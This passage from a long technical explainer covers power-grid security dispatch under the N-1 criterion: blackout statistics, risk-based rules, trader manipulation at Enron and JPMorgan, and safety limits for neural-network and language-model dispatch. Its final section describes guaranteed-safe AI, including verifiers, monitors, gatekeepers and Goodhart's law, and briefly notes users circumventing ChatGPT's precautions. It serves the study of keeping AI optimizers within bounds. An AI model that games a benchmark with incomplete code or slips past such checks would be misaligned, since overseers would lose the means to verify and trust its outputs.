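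The fit is uncertain because it depends on only about 59 large blackouts, and the lognormal distribution, which is also heavy-tailed, fits about as well. With either curve, ten years without a large blackout are weak evidence of safety. If half the harm comes from one blackout in 20, an observer could easily see none of these in that time and conclude that the margin was unnecessary.

### Whether economic pressure uses up the margin

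Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and David Newman have proposed self-organized criticality as an explanation for this pattern. With colleagues, they analysed 15 years of North American blackouts in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (2004). A self-organized critical system drifts by itself towards a state in which disturbances of every size occur. The standard example is a sandpile that grows one grain at a time until avalanches keep its slope roughly constant.

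On a power grid, the process would work as follows:

1. Demand grows, and companies use spare line capacity to sell cheap power.
2. The lines run closer to their limits, so blackouts become more frequent and can spread further.
3. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the equipment that failed.
4. The improved grid has spare capacity again, which growing demand and trade gradually use up.

If this is right, a new line reduces the risk for a while, but the grid later returns to roughly its old condition. Simulations of these steps produced a similar heavy tail. In some simulations, measures that prevented small blackouts made large ones more frequent.

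The heavy tail itself doesn't establish this explanation. Jean Carlson and John Doyle showed in 1999 that engineers can also produce a power law by designing a system to withstand expected failures at the least cost. Such a system copes well with those failures but can suffer very large losses from unexpected ones, even if no margin has been used up. The simulations are also limited as evidence, because the modellers built in the growth of demand and the repairs after each blackout.

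The N-1 criterion should also limit how much margin is lost to economic pressure. When a new line opens, a cost-minimizing dispatch will use it to carry cheap power until a post-contingency limit binds again. This may use up the capacity beyond what N-1 requires, but the N-1 margin remains as long as operators follow the rule. Extra capacity therefore gives lasting protection only if a rule stops the dispatch from using it.

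Titz, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) relied on such a rule to simulate Europe's future grid in *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems*. They first calculated an N-1-secure dispatch for every three hours of a year. They then removed two circuits at a time, disconnected any overloaded lines and recalculated the flows, repeating the last two steps until the overloads ended or the grid split. They tested about 1.1 billion double failures for each level of carbon dioxide emissions.

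The model resembles the 2022 grid when emissions are at 58 percent of their 1990 level. When emissions fell to zero and the lines stayed the same, splits that cut off at least 80 percent of demand became roughly a hundred times as common. Wind and solar power travelled further, and the grid had fewer heavy rotating machines to slow a change in frequency. These figures apply only after two circuits have already failed, so they don't give the yearly chance of a blackout.

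At 20 percent of 1990 emissions, 12 extra lines brought the risk of these very large splits back to the 2022 level, for about €140 million a year. Even at zero emissions, the lines needed to do this would cost less than €2.5 billion a year. But Titz and colleagues assumed that operators would hold all the new capacity in reserve. They warn that if traders used it, longer-distance flows could worsen the imbalance after a split.

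This fits the idea that trade uses up added margin, but it doesn't test that idea, because the model's dispatch never responds to the new lines. The model also treats all double failures as equally likely and leaves out voltage, so it could not reproduce a cascade like the one in Spain. Current European rules generally favour making full use of transmission capacity, so regulators would have to change them to keep the new lines in reserve.

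### The trend, and the missing comparison

If the rule had steadily made large blackouts rarer, a long record might show it. Paul Hines, Jay Apt and Sarosh Talukdar looked for such a trend in NERC's records from 1984 to 2006. They reported in *Large Blackouts in North America* (2009) that large blackouts had not become less frequent, even after they allowed for growth in demand and population and left out small events that companies may not have reported consistently.

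Carreras and his colleagues would expect a flat trend, but the trend would also be flat if the N-1 criterion had worked equally well throughout those years. The industry had adopted the rule long before 1984. A rule that prevented half of all cascades every year would lower the whole line without making it slope downward.

The records also include blackouts that N-1 was never meant to prevent, such as those from hurricanes that destroy many lines at once. They end in 2006, the year before the first mandatory standards took effect, so they cannot show whether enforcement helped. The improvements that NERC reports for 2024 cover too short a period to tell whether it did.

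There is no comparable grid without the rule to measure its effect against. All large North American utilities follow some version of N-1, and a grid that abandoned it would probably differ in other ways too. Operators could better estimate the rule's effect by recording every hour in which contingency analysis shows the grid is insecure, then comparing the outcomes of equipment failures in those hours with outcomes in secure hours. This comparison would still be imperfect, because grids tend to become insecure during storms, when further failures are also more likely.

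### Weighting failures by probability and severity

Researchers have proposed replacing the fixed list with a limit on risk. Roald, Vrakopoulou and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-based optimal power flow with probabilistic guarantees*, show how the two are related. They define the risk that outage i creates on line k as

R = P(i) × S(k|i)

Here P(i) stands for how likely outage i is, and S(k|i), the severity, measures how serious the load on line k would then be. Severity is zero until the load reaches 90 percent of the line's capacity, then rises to 1 at full capacity. Above capacity, it increases with the cost of removing the overload, and it climbs very steeply once the overload is too large for operators to remove in time.

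Suppose the limit on risk for each outage equals that outage's probability. Then P(i) × S(k|i) ≤ P(i), so the severity must not exceed 1, which is the ordinary N-1 criterion. N-1 is therefore one particular limit on risk. Under it, if one line trips 100 times as often as another, operators accept 100 times as much risk from it.

If every outage had the same risk limit, operators would protect more strongly against likely outages than rare ones. Suppose the limit equals the probability of a typical outage. After an outage twice as likely, no line could carry more than 95 percent of its capacity. After an outage half as likely, operators could accept a small overload if they could remove it.

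On a 30-bus test grid, replacing the N-1 rule with a risk limit reduced generation costs by only 0.12 percent. Allowing for errors in wind forecasts under the ordinary N-1 rule raised costs by 0.48 percent, so wind uncertainty affected costs more than the choice of rule did.

McCalley had reported much larger savings. McCalley (2012), in *New Security Tools for Real-Time Operation*, proposed a dispatch program that adds up risk over the whole grid:

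Risk = Σₖ Pr(k) × Σⱼ Sev(j, k)

Here Pr(k) is the probability of contingency k, and Sev(j, k) is the severity of the load on line j after that contingency. Only lines loaded above 90 percent of their emergency limit count toward the total. The program caps the total and in return allows individual lines to exceed their emergency limit by up to 20 percent. The reasoning is that a grid with many nearly full lines can be more dangerous than one with a single modest overload.

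McCalley suggested that operators choose the settings according to conditions, using a "highly secure mode" in bad weather or when the grid is stressed and a cheaper one on quiet days. They could also limit the permitted overload on each line to what nearby plants could remove in the time available.

In a test on New England's grid, he found savings of $2 million over ten hours of one day in June 2010. He assumed the same savings every weekday, which gave $520 million a year, and then scaled that up to $17 billion for the whole country, based on New England's 3 percent share. Ten hours of data cannot support such an estimate, because summer flows differ from those in other seasons and other regions have different networks.

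There is also some doubt about which program produced the savings. McCalley's heading refers to the version that keeps limits for each contingency, but his chart labels refer to one that drops them and caps only the total risk. Each case took about 20 minutes to solve, too long for a dispatch that changes every five minutes. McCalley listed five open questions: whether FERC would accept the method, whether operators would be comfortable with it, how it would affect electricity prices at each location, whether it would run fast enough, and whether he could show convincingly that it made the grid more secure.

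### GARPUR's comparison with N-1

A risk limit still keeps risk separate from fuel cost. The European Union's GARPUR project, which ran from 2013 to 2017, combined them in an optimization program that minimizes the sum of the cost of preventive action, the expected cost of corrective action and the expected cost of blackouts. The program can ignore contingencies that contribute very little risk. Dy Liacco avoided this trade-off between risk and cost in 1967 by fixing the level of reliability first and then minimizing cost.

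Geth, Ergun and colleagues (2017) compared a simplified version of this method with N-1 in *A broader comparison of different reliability criteria through the GARPUR quantification platform*. On a standard test grid with normal failure rates, prevention cost less under the GARPUR method than under N-1, and the risk of blackouts was similar. When they made failures 10 or 100 times as likely, prevention cost more under the GARPUR method, but in one test with the tenfold failure rate the total cost was 6 percent lower. They concluded that N-1 is too cautious when failures are unlikely and not cautious enough when they are likely.

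The result also depends on how much harm a blackout does. Economists express this as the value of lost load, the cost to customers of each megawatt-hour they don't receive. Geth and colleagues tried three values:

| Value of lost load per MWh | Rule | Preventive action | Expected corrective and blackout cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €26,000 | Both | €8,155 | €1,716 | €9,871 |
| €5,000 | Both | €8,155 | €330 | €8,485 |
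| €1,000 | N-1 | €8,155 | €66 | €8,221 |
| €1,000 | GARPUR | €0 | €6,001 | €6,001 |

At the two higher values, protection cost the same under each method. At €1,000, the GARPUR method called for no preventive spending and reduced the total cost by 27 percent, but the expected cost of corrective action and blackouts rose about ninetyfold. A regulator who set the value too low could therefore remove the preventive margin unintentionally.

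These figures conflict with another table in the same report. For what appears to be the €26,000 case, that table gives the same total for N-1 but a total 5.4 percent lower for the GARPUR method. Geth and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the size of the saving in this case is unclear.

They also tested a model of the grid in southeastern France, with 450 nodes and 641 lines. A version of the method that handled preventive and corrective actions separately gave the same total cost as N-1 in all 12 hours they studied. A version that optimized both together cost 2.1 percent less in the one hour for which they report a comparison, but it took much longer to run and often reached its time limit without finding the best solution.

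The differences were small partly because double failures were so unlikely in the model that preventing them was rarely worthwhile. If nobody has noticed that two failures share a cause, the GARPUR method would ignore the pair, just as an N-1 list does. A probabilistic rule improves on N-1 only if someone has estimated the correlations between failures as well as the individual failure rates.

### N-1 with uncertain forecasts

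Grid operators can also use probability without assigning one to each failure. Molodchyk and colleagues, two of whom work for the German grid operator 50Hertz, kept the N-1 list and treated the forecasts of wind and solar power as uncertain. They aimed for a redispatch in which the chance of overloading a line after any single line failure is at most 5 percent. The program calculates how the plants should adjust their output as the wind and sunshine change, instead of setting one fixed output for each plant.

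The program works in rounds, like the screening in ordinary SCED. On a 118-bus test grid with 24 added wind and solar plants, the first solution ignored outages, and any of three outages would have overloaded the same line in at least 99 percent of 10,000 simulated forecasts. After the program added a limit for the worst of the three, one outage still caused an overload in about 7 percent of the forecasts. The program then added a limit for that outage, and no overloads remained.

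This took 53 seconds, compared with almost 23 minutes to solve a separate problem for each of the 10,000 forecasts. The tradeoff is a cautious margin. The program models the wind and solar forecasts with beta distributions but sets the margin with a formula that holds for any distribution, which keeps the average flow about 4.5 standard deviations below the limit. If the flows followed a normal distribution, fewer than two standard deviations would be enough, so a margin fitted to the actual distribution could let operators use the lines more fully.

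Under ordinary N-1 redispatch, a plan that is secure for the forecast weather may be insecure for the actual weather. The method protects against this but doesn't address failures outside the contingency list.

### The case for keeping N-1

The N-1 criterion doesn't require failure probabilities, which are hard to estimate for the events that matter most. In the 15 years before the 1977 blackout, lightning had twice caused the kind of double outage that began it. Even if the underlying rate had been constant, that record would be consistent with anything from about one such outage every two years to one every 60. A risk-based dispatch could differ greatly depending on which rate in that range it used. Severity is no easier to estimate, because it depends on how far a cascade would spread.

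The criterion is also simple to check. Contingency analysis identifies a particular failure, the line it would overload and the size of the overload, all of which help the operator decide what to do. If a program reports only that total risk is 8 percent too high, the operator first has to find out why.

Enforcement is easier for the same reason. An investigator can take the state of the grid at a given time, remove one component and calculate whether the remaining lines would have stayed within their limits. To show that a company had broken a limit on risk, the investigator would also have to prove that the company's probability and severity estimates were wrong, and the company would have a financial reason to choose low estimates. N-1 doesn't remove this temptation entirely, since Con Edison benefited from how it classified pairs of lines, but a dispute about a list is easier to settle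 than one about a probability model.

The strongest objection to N-1 is that it treats common and rare failures alike. The more dangerous result is too little protection when failures become more likely. Operators can correct this without giving up the rule by adding protection at those times, as Con Edison did with its storm watch. Relaxing the rule for rare failures would save money, but the savings in these studies were modest, except in McCalley's extrapolation and the cases with a very low value of lost load. In New England, ignoring the paired lines would have raised the market's surplus by less than 1 percent on average, even in the summer of 2005.

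## Stronger optimizers against the constraints: electricity traders and neural networks

SCED takes its inputs as given. If a trader offers a plant's power for less than it costs, or an engineer enters the wrong rating for a line, SCED finds the cheapest dispatch for those numbers. It doesn't search for flaws in its own constraints or in the rules that determine who gets paid. Electricity traders do, because a single flaw can be worth millions of dollars. Neural networks that imitate SCED don't look for flaws to profit from, but they can break limits that SCED would have met.

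### Enron and the lines that were out of service

California ran short of power in 2000 and 2001. Prices soared, and the state's grid operator, CAISO, repeatedly ordered utilities to cut off customers. The FERC staff report *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003) examines how the energy trader Enron and other sellers took advantage. One scheme, "wheel-out", earned payments for relieving congestion without relieving any.

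Companies told CAISO in advance how much power they planned to send over each tie to a neighbouring grid. If the schedules exceeded what a tie could carry, CAISO charged companies that added to the congestion and paid companies that reduced it, for example by scheduling power in the opposite direction. With invented figures, the scheme worked like this:

1. A tie is out of service, so its capacity is zero. Other companies have scheduled 100 MW into California over it.
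2. A trader schedules 50 MW out of California over the same tie. On paper, this cancels half of the excess flow, and CAISO's price for the relief is $30 per megawatt-hour.
3. CAISO cuts the trader's schedule because the tie cannot carry any power.
4. The trader still collects 50 × $30 = $1,500 for the hour.

The tie carried no power before or after the trader's schedule, so the scheme overloaded no equipment. Its cost was financial, because CAISO paid for the schedule without requiring the power to flow.

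Sempra, another trading company, told the investigators that CAISO's notices about ties were only informational, and that it had not known that CAISO would cut its schedules. FERC's staff rejected this because any company can expect CAISO to cut a schedule on a line that is out of service. But trading records alone could not prove intent. According to Modern Power Systems, CAISO found trades that matched the patterns in Enron's memos but could not say with certainty when, or even whether, companies had used the strategies. FERC's staff had a stronger case because they also had internal e-mails and memos.

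Those e-mails show that the schemes spread through partnerships. Enron offered to trade on behalf of small utilities for a share of the profits. It ran a congestion-relief scheme with the city of Redding, using the city's rights on lines outside CAISO's control. FERC's staff concluded that most of the public utilities in the market had probably used at least some of the strategies, so punishing Enron alone would not have solved the problem.

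### Reserves that existed only on paper

Some of the schemes did threaten physical security. Sellers of "firm" energy hold reserves in case their supply fails, while sellers of "non-firm" energy do not. Enron bought non-firm energy and resold it as firm, which NERC's rules prohibited. The grid operator receiving the power would assume that the seller held reserves and would hold none for that power itself, so nobody would have reserves to replace it if the supply failed.

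Enron's memos argued that the practice brought extra power into California, and that Enron bore the financial risk because it would have to buy replacement energy if the supply failed. But having to buy replacement energy doesn't guarantee that a plant is ready to generate it when the supply fails.

In another scheme, "get shorty", traders sold reserves a day ahead and bought them back more cheaply an hour ahead. CAISO's rules allowed this, but sellers had to name the generating unit that would provide the reserve, and Enron named units without having arranged any reserve from them. According to CAISO's data, Enron and four other companies made more than $57 million from buying back reserves, of which Enron made only $5 million. The data can't be used to separate the legitimate trades from those based on false information.

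The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that California officials claimed Enron's strategies had triggered blackouts. The finding about non-firm energy supports a weaker claim, that some trades left the grid with less reserve than its operators believed. FERC's *Western Energy Crisis Settlements* also lists drought, inadequate infrastructure and flawed market design among the conditions that contributed to the manipulation.

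### Prohibiting the schemes and removing the profit

FERC's staff found that many of the strategies had violated antigaming provisions already in the market rules. They recommended an explicit ban on false information, and proceedings in which 37 companies would have to justify their trades or give up the profits. They also recommended a single congestion management system for the whole West, which would have made the congestion schemes impossible.

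A ban works only if investigators detect violations, whereas a better market design can remove the profit from manipulation. The staff put much of the blame on market design. FERC states in its summary of the findings that attempts at manipulation would not have succeeded without underlying problems in the market.

Congress strengthened the ban in 2005 by giving FERC broad authority over market manipulation. California changed its market design in 2009, when CAISO began to calculate prices at each location from a detailed model of its network. The West still had no single system for managing congestion, and traders soon found other rules to exploit.

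### JPMorgan's bids for make-whole payments

A plant that CAISO tells to run may earn less from the market than it spends on starting up and running at minimum output. CAISO covers the shortfall with a make-whole payment, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013).

JPMorgan's energy trading company controlled the bidding for several inefficient plants that usually cost too much to run at market prices. From September 2010 to November 2012, it bid in ways designed to collect such payments. Troutman's *JPMorgan Settles FERC Manipulation Allegations for $410 Million* (2013) lists alleged schemes that included submitting negative day-ahead bids, collecting high payments for changing output, and giving false information about the generating units.

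Suppose a plant has a minimum output of 100 MW and costs $60 per megawatt-hour to run, while the market price is $35. An honest bid of $60 would leave it switched off. If the trader instead bids −$30, offering to pay to produce, the program schedules the plant as if it were the cheapest on the grid. At its minimum output, the plant earns $3,500 an hour and spends $6,000.

An accurate make-whole payment of $2,500 would only let the trader break even. If the formula instead puts the plant's costs at $9,000, CAISO pays $5,500 and the trader makes a profit of $3,000 an hour. The remaining $2,500 of the payment is waste, because other plants could have produced the same power for $3,500. The solver worked correctly, but the bid it used did not reflect the plant's cost.

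Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices* describes a related approach, in which JPMorgan submitted bids that it expected would lead CAISO to dispatch the plants manually, on terms that qualified them for make-whole payments.

FERC approved a settlement with JPMorgan on 30 July 2013 in its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013). According to ABF Journal, JPMorgan paid a $285 million penalty and gave up $125 million in profits, of which $124 million went to customers in California and $1 million to customers in the Midwest. The bank admitted to the bidding practices but did not admit that they had broken the rule against manipulation.

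The negative bids probably didn't make the grid less secure, since running an extra plant usually adds reserve. False information about a plant is more dangerous because operators may rely on it after a failure.

CAISO fixed at least one of its payment rules directly. In 2011, it discovered that a flawed make-whole formula was causing overpayments and that certain bidding practices were making them worse. It changed the formula and recalculated past payments, expecting to recover $52 million, according to Troutman Energy Report.

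### Why a small average error can hide a broken limit

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers train one to imitate SCED by adjusting these numbers until its outputs on thousands of solved dispatch problems are close to the solver's. The trained network can estimate a new dispatch in well under a millisecond.

Small prediction errors can break a limit because the cheapest dispatch usually lies exactly on one. In the three-bus triangle, the N-1 rule limits the cheap plant at bus 1 to 200 MW, and the cheapest dispatch uses all of it, at $9,000 an hour. Suppose a network predicts 198 MW half the time and 202 MW the other half, with the plant at bus 3 making up the difference. These dispatches cost $9,060 and $8,940 an hour, so the average error is zero for both output and cost. But half the predictions, the ones at 202 MW, break the N-1 limit, and these look cheaper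 than the true optimum.

In *AT-SKM-Net*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this on three standard test grids. They trained neural networks on some line outages and tested them on others, with demand between 80 and 120 percent of the usual level. The table shows results for the outages left out of training. "Corrected" refers to their own method, which adjusts a network's answer until it meets the limits. Violations are in the test model's units, and anything above 0.00001 counts as a violation.

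| Test grid | Cost gap, plain network | Largest broken limit, plain network | Cost gap, corrected | Largest broken limit, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 57 buses | 5.379% | 193 | 0.008% | 0 |
| 118 buses | 1.481% | 664 | 0.025% | 0 |
| 300 buses | 0.367% | 8,520 | 0.110% | 0 |

The plain network's cost was closest to the optimum on the largest grid, but its largest violation of a limit was also on that grid. A more complex network that used the grid's layout had a cost only 0.068 percent from the optimum there, but it broke one limit by 538 even on outages from its training set.

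### Moving a prediction back inside the limits

The correction is a projection, which moves a prediction to a nearby point that satisfies every constraint. Suppose a network predicts 202 MW at bus 1 and 101 MW at bus 3, when demand is 300 MW. Together the outputs exceed demand by 3 MW, so the program subtracts 1.5 MW from each, giving 200.5 and 99.5 MW. Bus 1 is still over its 200 MW limit, so the program moves 0.5 MW from bus 1 to bus 3, which leaves the total unchanged and gives 200 and 100 MW.

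On a larger grid, fixing one limit can break another, so the program repeats the second step. In each round it samples the limits, finds the one the dispatch breaks most badly, and corrects that violation. Zhang and colleagues sped this up by training a neural network to predict which limits will matter, then using those predictions to draw 80 percent of each sample and drawing the rest at random.

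The random part protects against bad predictions. Zhang and colleagues prove that the corrections converge on average towards a dispatch that meets all the limits, as long as every limit has some chance of being selected. Leaving out important limits slows the program much more than including irrelevant ones. When they removed half of the important limits from the predicted set on the 118-bus grid, the average number of rounds rose from about 16 to 30. Adding three irrelevant limits for every important one raised it only to 19.

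On the 300-bus grid, the whole process took 10.6 milliseconds, compared with 64.4 for PyPower, an open-source solver. The speedup was smaller on smaller grids and might also be smaller against the commercial solvers that grid operators use.

The test also seems to have been easier than full N-1 dispatch. The 300-bus problem has 960 inequality limits, two for each of the grid's 411 lines and 69 generators. Requiring a single dispatch to survive all 322 outages in the test would take more than 250,000 limits. The program therefore appears to find a good dispatch for a grid that has already lost a line, without checking whether that dispatch would survive another loss.

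### Bounding the worst case

Engineers can also test a network before using it, by calculating the worst output it could produce for any input in a given range. If that output stays within a limit, they have proved that the network will never break the limit for inputs in that range. Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI hope to extend such proofs to much more general systems.

Interval bound propagation is a fast way to do this. It replaces each number in the network with a range and calculates the range of every later result. Suppose demand d in the triangle is between 280 and 300 MW, and a small network calculates a = 2d and b = 1.5d, then sets the output at bus 1 to 45 + a − b. This simplifies to 45 + 0.5d, so the true maximum is 195 MW, which is below 200.

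The interval method uses the formula without simplifying it. It calculates that a is at most 600 and b is at least 420, which gives an upper bound of 225 MW on the output. This bound is valid but too loose to prove that the network is safe. If the program splits the demand range into ten pieces of 2 MW and repeats the calculation for each, the highest bound is 198 MW, which does prove it. Splitting every range this way is impractical for a network with hundreds of inputs.

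In 2020 Andreas Venzke, Spyros Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues calculated exact worst cases for neural networks trained for dispatch on test grids of up to 300 buses. Some of the worst violations were about ten times as large as those found by testing samples, so finding no violations in a large random test set is weak evidence that a network never breaks a limit.

*Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* uses the same technique to bound the best possible result of the dispatch problem itself, without a trained network. The result is the market's surplus minus penalties for broken limits, including limits after each outage. If the upper bound is negative, no dispatch can give an acceptable result, so operators needn't look for one.

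The average gap between this bound and the true optimum was below 4 percent on every grid small enough to check, but the largest gap was almost 23 percent. The method averaged about 24 seconds on a grid with 8,316 buses and 6,289 contingencies. Nobody knows how tight the bounds are at that size, because the solver used for comparison ran out of memory on grids with more than 617 buses.

These proofs apply to the linear model of the grid, with the ratings engineers have entered. They would not have revealed the overgrown trees in Ohio in 2003 or the rising voltage in Spain in 2025.

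### The smallest change in demand that defeats every dispatch

Projection needs at least one dispatch that satisfies all the limits. If demand changes too much, there may be none. In *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, Chevalier and Wheeler (2025) looked for the smallest change in demand that leaves no such dispatch in the linear model.

Suppose the plant at bus 3 of the triangle can produce at most 150 MW. Bus 1 can supply at most 200 MW under the N-1 rule, so no dispatch can meet a demand above 350 MW. Demand is now 300 MW, so any increase of more than 50 MW makes the problem unsolvable. Showing that no smaller change does so requires a rule that gives a workable dispatch for every smaller change. Here, the rule is to keep bus 1 at 200 MW and let bus 3 cover any increase or decrease of up to 50 MW. Since the two results agree, 50 MW is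 the largest change in demand, up or down, that can always be met.

On a larger grid, Chevalier and Wheeler run two searches at once. One program looks for a small change in demand, together with a proof that no dispatch can meet it. The other looks for a rule that adjusts the plants to handle every change up to some size, and makes that size as large as possible. If the two sizes match, the programs together prove that this is the smallest change the grid can't meet, which neither could have proved alone.

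They matched to within 1 percent on six of seven test grids, each time in less than a second. On the seventh, with 118 buses, the answer lies between 0.409 and 0.580, measured as the sum of the squared changes. The tests did not include contingencies, though Chevalier and Wheeler say the method could. They also expect the method to scale poorly to grids with thousands of buses.

On the 57-bus grid, the smallest harmful change raised some customers' demand and lowered others', each by a very small amount. Ordinary tests can easily miss such a pattern. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested their networks by scaling all demand up or down by the same percentage.

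### Whether operators use learned dispatch

It is unclear whether any grid operator had put learned dispatch into service by 2026. The 2025 and 2026 results cited here all come from test grids or competition data, and PJM and ERCOT still describe SCED as the program that dispatches their plants. Operators have used neural networks to forecast demand since the 1990s, but SCED enforces the line limits whatever forecast it receives.

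The speed may not matter much for real-time dispatch, since saving 50 milliseconds is of little use to a program that runs every five minutes. It could matter more in studies that solve thousands of cases, such as the redispatch test with 10,000 wind and solar forecasts.

### Language models that write the dispatch problem

Some researchers want language models to write the dispatch problem and leave the solving to ordinary software. An operator might ask for lower line ratings during a heatwave, and the model would write the code. Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ProOPF*, tested this with 121 requests at four levels of difficulty:

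| Level | What the request involves | Best score without extra training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A stated change, such as 10 percent more demand at one bus | 94% |
| 2 | A change the model must infer, such as lower ratings in a heatwave | 7% |
| 3 | A stated change and a new structure, such as added N-1 constraints | 38% |
| 4 | An inferred change and a new structure | 0% |

These scores come from six models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Pro, the best of which averaged 37 percent. GPT-5.2 solved 27 percent of the hardest requests and Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 23 percent when Shen and colleagues gave them sample code and guidance on turning descriptions into numbers. A smaller model that the team trained on 12,000 examples solved 12 percent. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may do considerably better.

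Shen and colleagues count an answer as correct if the code runs and its minimum cost matches the reference solution, so an answer with missing constraints can pass. In the triangle, losing any one of the three lines gives the same 200 MW limit at bus 1, so a model that wrote constraints for only one outage would still get $9,000 an hour. If an engineer later lowered the rating of one line, SCED could choose an insecure dispatch because of the missing constraints, without reporting any violation.

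Code that crashes is less dangerous because the operator notices at once. Contingency analysis could catch the missing outages, but only if its list of outages comes from a source other than the code the language model wrote.

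## What carries over to bounding an AI optimizer

Grid operators can let SCED minimize cost as aggressively as possible because engineers fix its limits in advance and a separate program checks each result. Some AI researchers hope to control much more capable systems in a similar way. An AI system could search freely for the best plan but act only on plans that provably stay within fixed bounds.

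### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs would affect the world.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

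The AI system can be as hard to understand as any large neural network, because the verifier must approve its outputs before they take effect. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of release.

They mention power grids as infrastructure that such methods could help protect but don't discuss the N-1 criterion, so the following comparison is not theirs.

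| Component | Counterpart in N-1 dispatch | A case in which the counterpart failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World model | The network model, with its line ratings and the estimated state of the grid | Ohio, 2003: trees had grown so close to the lines that the ratings were wrong |
| Safety specification | The contingency list and the limits after each failure | Spain, 2025: no limit covered the voltages inside power plants |
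| Verifier | Contingency analysis | Ohio, 2003: FirstEnergy did not run it after losing a line |

The two approaches also handle unpredictability similarly. People are too complex to model exactly, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person's behaviour as a set of possibilities. The verifier would then have to show that the specification holds for every possibility in the set, without knowing how likely each one is. Under N-1, operators likewise plan for every listed failure without needing to know how likely each one is.

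Contingency analysis can test every outage on its list because the list is finite. If the dispatch passes, the result is as good as a proof, as long as the grid model is right. An AI system that reads text could receive far more inputs than any program could test, so its verifier would need an argument that covers them all at once. Interval bound propagation provides such an argument for small neural networks that dispatch power, but its bounds can be very loose.

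Dalrymple and colleagues also want a specification that the system can satisfy completely. An AI system told to minimize harm would always have a reason to do more, perhaps by drastic means. N-1 limits can be satisfied completely, because once the flow after an outage is within the emergency rating, reducing it further does not improve SCED's objective. Penalty factors weaken these limits by letting SCED exceed them at a set cost.

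### How long a guarantee lasts

A proof is only as reliable as its world model. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. If the verifier has proved a plan safe for n steps, the plan is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A program that runs every five minutes, as SCED does, takes 105,120 steps a year. The guarantee for a whole year is about 90 percent if ε is one in a million, but 35 percent if ε is one in 100,000.

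One remedy is to shorten the period. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting an AI system operate for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. Control rooms do something similar when they test each new dispatch against fresh readings. But if PJM cannot approve a new dispatch, the old instructions stay in force, which may not be safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a monitor that checks for signs that the world model is wrong, with a simpler backup system to take over if it is. Switching off the AI system may not be enough, because a self-driving car whose controller shuts down at speed still needs something to stop it. On the grid, the state estimator does part of the monitor's work when it discards readings that don't fit the model. Automatic load shedding is such a backup, because its relays need no instructions from the control room.

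### ARIA's programme and the electricity grid

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies its outputs before anyone uses them.

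By May 2026 the plan had changed, for two reasons given in Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so the agency moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so ARIA shifted the programme towards making society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

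The first applications are in cybersecurity, and ARIA also expected early work on microelectronics. Ammann lists grid balancing and energy-system dispatch only as possible applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page set 31 October 2026 as the deadline for one round of proposals and 30 November as the date for notifying applicants.

Ammann does use the grid as a technical example. Proving directly that a neural network controlling a power grid keeps it stable may be intractable. An alternative is to train a second network to find a certificate, a mathematical object that implies stability and is much easier to check than to find. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number keeps falling until the system comes to rest, the system is stable. A small trusted program could check the function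 that the second network finds. This method might help verify stability in the seconds after a failure, which SCED leaves to separate studies.

ARIA has funded one electricity project, SAGEflex, at the University of Oxford. It deals with small devices, whereas SCED dispatches large plants. Great Britain expects to add millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries over the next decade. Small changes in when these devices use power could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants, according to Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*.

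The team wants to coordinate the devices with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many programs learn by trial and error to work together. Grid operators have not adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees, according to *ARIA SAGEflex*, the project page of Oxford's Power Systems Architecture Lab (PSAL). The lab plans to develop test problems, build a platform for training and testing, and then extend the platform to work with a gatekeeper. When the University of Oxford (2025) announced the award in April 2025, it said the aim was to give operators enough confidence to use the method. The team has since produced a learning method, GradMAP, for coordinating large numbers of devices. It is unclear how much of the gatekeeper existed by late 2026.

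If millions of chargers and heat pumps run copies of the same learned program, one flaw could make them all respond wrongly to the same disturbance, much as dozens of data centres disconnected together in Virginia in 2024. A gatekeeper that followed the N-1 list and tested the loss of each device separately would not detect this risk.

### When a limit is wrong

The three-bus triangle shows how a line can be overloaded when the verifier works but the world model is wrong. A $20 plant at bus 1 and a $50 plant at bus 3 supply 300 MW, and the N-1 rule limits the cheap plant to the lines' emergency rating of 200 MW. Suppose the lines can actually carry only 180 MW in an emergency. SCED, still using the 200 MW rating, dispatches 200 MW from the cheap plant, at a total cost of $9,000 an hour. If any line trips, the surviving route carries 11 percent more than its actual emergency limit.

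Any output up to 180 MW at bus 1, or 90 percent of the range available to SCED, would have been secure. But the remaining 10 percent was the cheapest part, so SCED selected an output there. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the general problem as Goodhart's law, in which a measure that tracks safety well under normal conditions can stop doing so when it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification may need to be more accurate when the AI system is better at optimizing.

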